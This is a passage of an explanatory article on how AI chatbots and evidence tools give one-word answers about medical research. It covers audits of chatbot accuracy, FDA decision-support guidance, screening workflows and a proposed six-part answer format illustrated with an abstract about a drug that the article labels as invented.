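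The researchers chose subjects prone to misinformation and wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. They acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. The chatbots also had no abstract to read, so the audit provides little evidence of how well a model reports a study.

Answers to closed questions, which had a fixed set of options, were better. Open questions produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. This doesn't mean short answers are safer in general, because the open questions often asked for lists, and a list contains more statements that can be wrong.

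A newer and much smaller audit found fewer serious problems. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (2026) put 11 questions about a wrist injury to each of four chatbots. Eight of the 44 answers contained something inaccurate or misleading, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no such errors. No answer met the criterion for potentially harmful advice. The questions weren't designed to provoke errors, so comparing the two audits can't show how much models improved in between.

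### Tools that count yes and no papers

The Consensus Meter shows many researchers one-word answers, sorting papers into yes, no, possibly and mixed. According to a product listing by the software marketplace SoftwareOne, it classifies the first 20 relevant papers and shows its sources and quotes from them. This is much better than a bare label because readers can check them.

The meter's total is harder to defend. Tay points out in *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* that the meter is essentially vote counting, which specialists in combining evidence have warned against for decades. One reason is that adding trials can make a wrong majority more likely. If a useful drug is tested in trials so small that each has only about a 29% chance of a significant result, most of the votes will be "no" about 87% of the time with ten trials and about 96% of the time with 20. A pooled analysis of the same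 20 trials would almost certainly find the benefit.

Tay gives the example of a search on whether personality affects career success, where 16 papers counted as yes and one as mixed. SMU Libraries describe what appears to be the same search, in which the tool labelled three of the 16 as randomised trials. Researchers can't assign people a personality at random, so either those trials tested something else or the tool mislabelled them. The tool also shows the papers' average age, citation count and journal ranking, but none of these would reveal such a mistake.

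### What American regulators expect

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains which decision-support software falls outside that category. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It works from medical information, such as patient records or published studies.
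3. It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace or direct it.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation.

Under FDA's reading, software that gives one specific treatment recommendation fails the third criterion. FDA's 2022 guidance linked single outputs to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, according to NAMSA's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited Final Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software*. The 2026 version keeps that reading, but FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, notes that FDA doesn't define how a developer should decide what is "clinically appropriate".

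A "yes" to "Did the drug reduce infections in this trial?" is a report on a published study, but a "yes" to "Should this patient take the drug?" is a single treatment recommendation, which needs the exception. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers counts as a device, although FDA has other policies that relax the rules for some low-risk products.

The guidance illustrates the fourth criterion with a tool that ranks cancer drugs using clinical studies. The tool identifies the full study reports and summarises the strength of each study, including the number of patients, the outcomes, whether the study was randomised and what the comparison group received. To avoid overloading the reader, FDA also recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available. If a task is too urgent for a clinician to review the basis for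 the software's recommendation, the software doesn't meet the criterion. The guidance isn't binding, but it describes a sensible minimum even for developers outside the United States.

### Where one word is enough

When researchers use labels to sort papers for a systematic review, nobody treats a patient based on a single label. In the screening software Covidence, reviewers vote yes, no or maybe on each abstract, and a "maybe" counts as a yes, so the paper moves forward (Covidence, *FAQ*). A developer can apply the same rule to a model's votes, so that reviewers spend some extra time reading but don't lose a study because the model answered "maybe".

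Suppose a search finds 5,000 abstracts, of which 100 are relevant. A model passes 95 of the relevant ones and a tenth of the others, so people read 585 papers instead of 5,000. The main concern is the five relevant papers it rejected. A random check of the rejected papers is a poor way to find them. Even if a check of 300 found nothing relevant, 1% of all the rejected papers, or about 44, could still be relevant. It's better to test the model on studies already known to be relevant and count how many it rejects.

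One-word answers also work for extracting data, provided someone checks a sample of them for errors. Suppose a model labels 400 of 1,000 abstracts as randomised trials. A person checks 100 of the "yes" labels and finds 5 wrong, then checks 100 of the "no" labels and finds 10 wrong. The corrected total is 400 × 0.95 + 600 × 0.10, or 440, give or take about 40. Because this corrects only the total and not the individual labels, it helps a researcher describing a field but not a patient reading one abstract.

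Large tests of models, such as those that reverse results or reword questions across thousands of abstracts, also need labels that software can score.

### Why a longer warning is not the answer

Adding caveats to correct a misleading "yes" also lengthens the answer, which can make readers more confident in it. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. Readers' AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations, compared with 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

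General warnings apply to every answer, so they don't show readers which ones to doubt. Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard disclaimer or a series of cards on the risks of language models, some of them specific to health. The cards lowered trust by a little under half a standard deviation, but people didn't become more confident about when to rely on a model.

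Readers may also pay little attention to how a system explains its answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the type of explanation made no difference to people's confidence in their decisions, and the system's certainty made only a slight difference. Without an explanation, average confidence was 5.88 on a seven-point scale when the system was very certain and 5.68 when it wasn't.

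Together, these studies support giving readers a few specific facts about a trial rather than paragraphs of caveats. None of them shows that readers skip long caveats, and some readers want the detail.

### A short answer format

The format recommended here has six parts, chosen from the checklist of qualifications because an abstract or a review can usually supply them. This abstract, including the drug nelorin, is invented:

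> Objective: To test whether nelorin prevents repeat urinary infections. Methods: We randomly assigned 1,200 women aged 18 to 50 with at least three infections in the past year to take nelorin or a placebo daily for six months. Results: At least one infection occurred in 228 of 600 women (38%) taking nelorin and 270 of 600 (45%) taking placebo (difference 7 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 1 to 13). Diarrhoea occurred in 72 women (12%) taking nelorin and 42 (7%) taking placebo.

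The question is "Does nelorin prevent repeat urinary infections?"

| Part | Entry | What a reader may assume from "yes" alone |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Yes, in this trial, but with more diarrhoea | It works and is safe |
| Population and comparator | Women aged 18 to 50 with at least three infections in the past year; placebo | It works for anyone, and better than the usual treatment |
| Size of effect | 7 fewer women per 100 had an infection (95% confidence interval 1 to 13 fewer) | It prevents most infections |
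| Study type | One randomised trial, 1,200 women, six months | Many studies agree |
| Certainty | Not rated: no systematic review found | The question is settled |
| Supporting quotation | "At least one infection occurred in 228 of 600 women (38%) taking nelorin and 270 of 600 (45%) taking placebo..." | The model read the abstract correctly |

On a small screen, the first line can show the most important parts: "Yes, in this trial: 38% of women had another infection with nelorin, against 45% with placebo, but more had diarrhoea." The rest can appear underneath or after a tap. This first line is about as long as the short explanations Steyvers and colleagues used.

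The verdict includes diarrhoea because it could change a decision. For every 100 women treated, 7 fewer had an infection and 5 more had diarrhoea, and some women would reasonably refuse the treatment for that reason. If an abstract has no information on harms, the verdict should mention that instead, at least for drugs and surgery.

The format also separates a "no" from an inconclusive result, which would get the verdict "Not shown either way". If the model's confidence is below the threshold for answering, the system can leave the verdict blank and still show the study type and the quotation.

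An answer with more parts has more chances for error. If each of the six parts is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, only about 89% of answers will be entirely correct. Software can catch some errors by matching the quotation to the abstract and recalculating the percentages from the patient counts. It can't easily detect that a model has copied the wrong age range, so a person should check the age range in a sample of answers.

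### Whether anyone has tested it on readers

Nobody seems to have tested this six-part format on readers against a bare yes or no, but there is some evidence for one part, the quotation from the abstract. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. A quotation might also reduce reliance on wrong answers, or it might make them look better supported than they are.

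A developer could compare the full format with bare labels in a fairly simple experiment. One group of readers would see only the labels and another would see the full format, both based on the same abstracts and including some deliberately wrong answers. The developer would then ask readers whether each result applied to a particular patient, such as a 70-year-old woman in the nelorin example, and whether they would act on it. If 60% of readers accept a wrong bare answer and the full format lowers that to 50%, the experiment would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should also measure acceptance of right answers, since a format that made readers distrust everything would reduce acceptance of wrong answers too.
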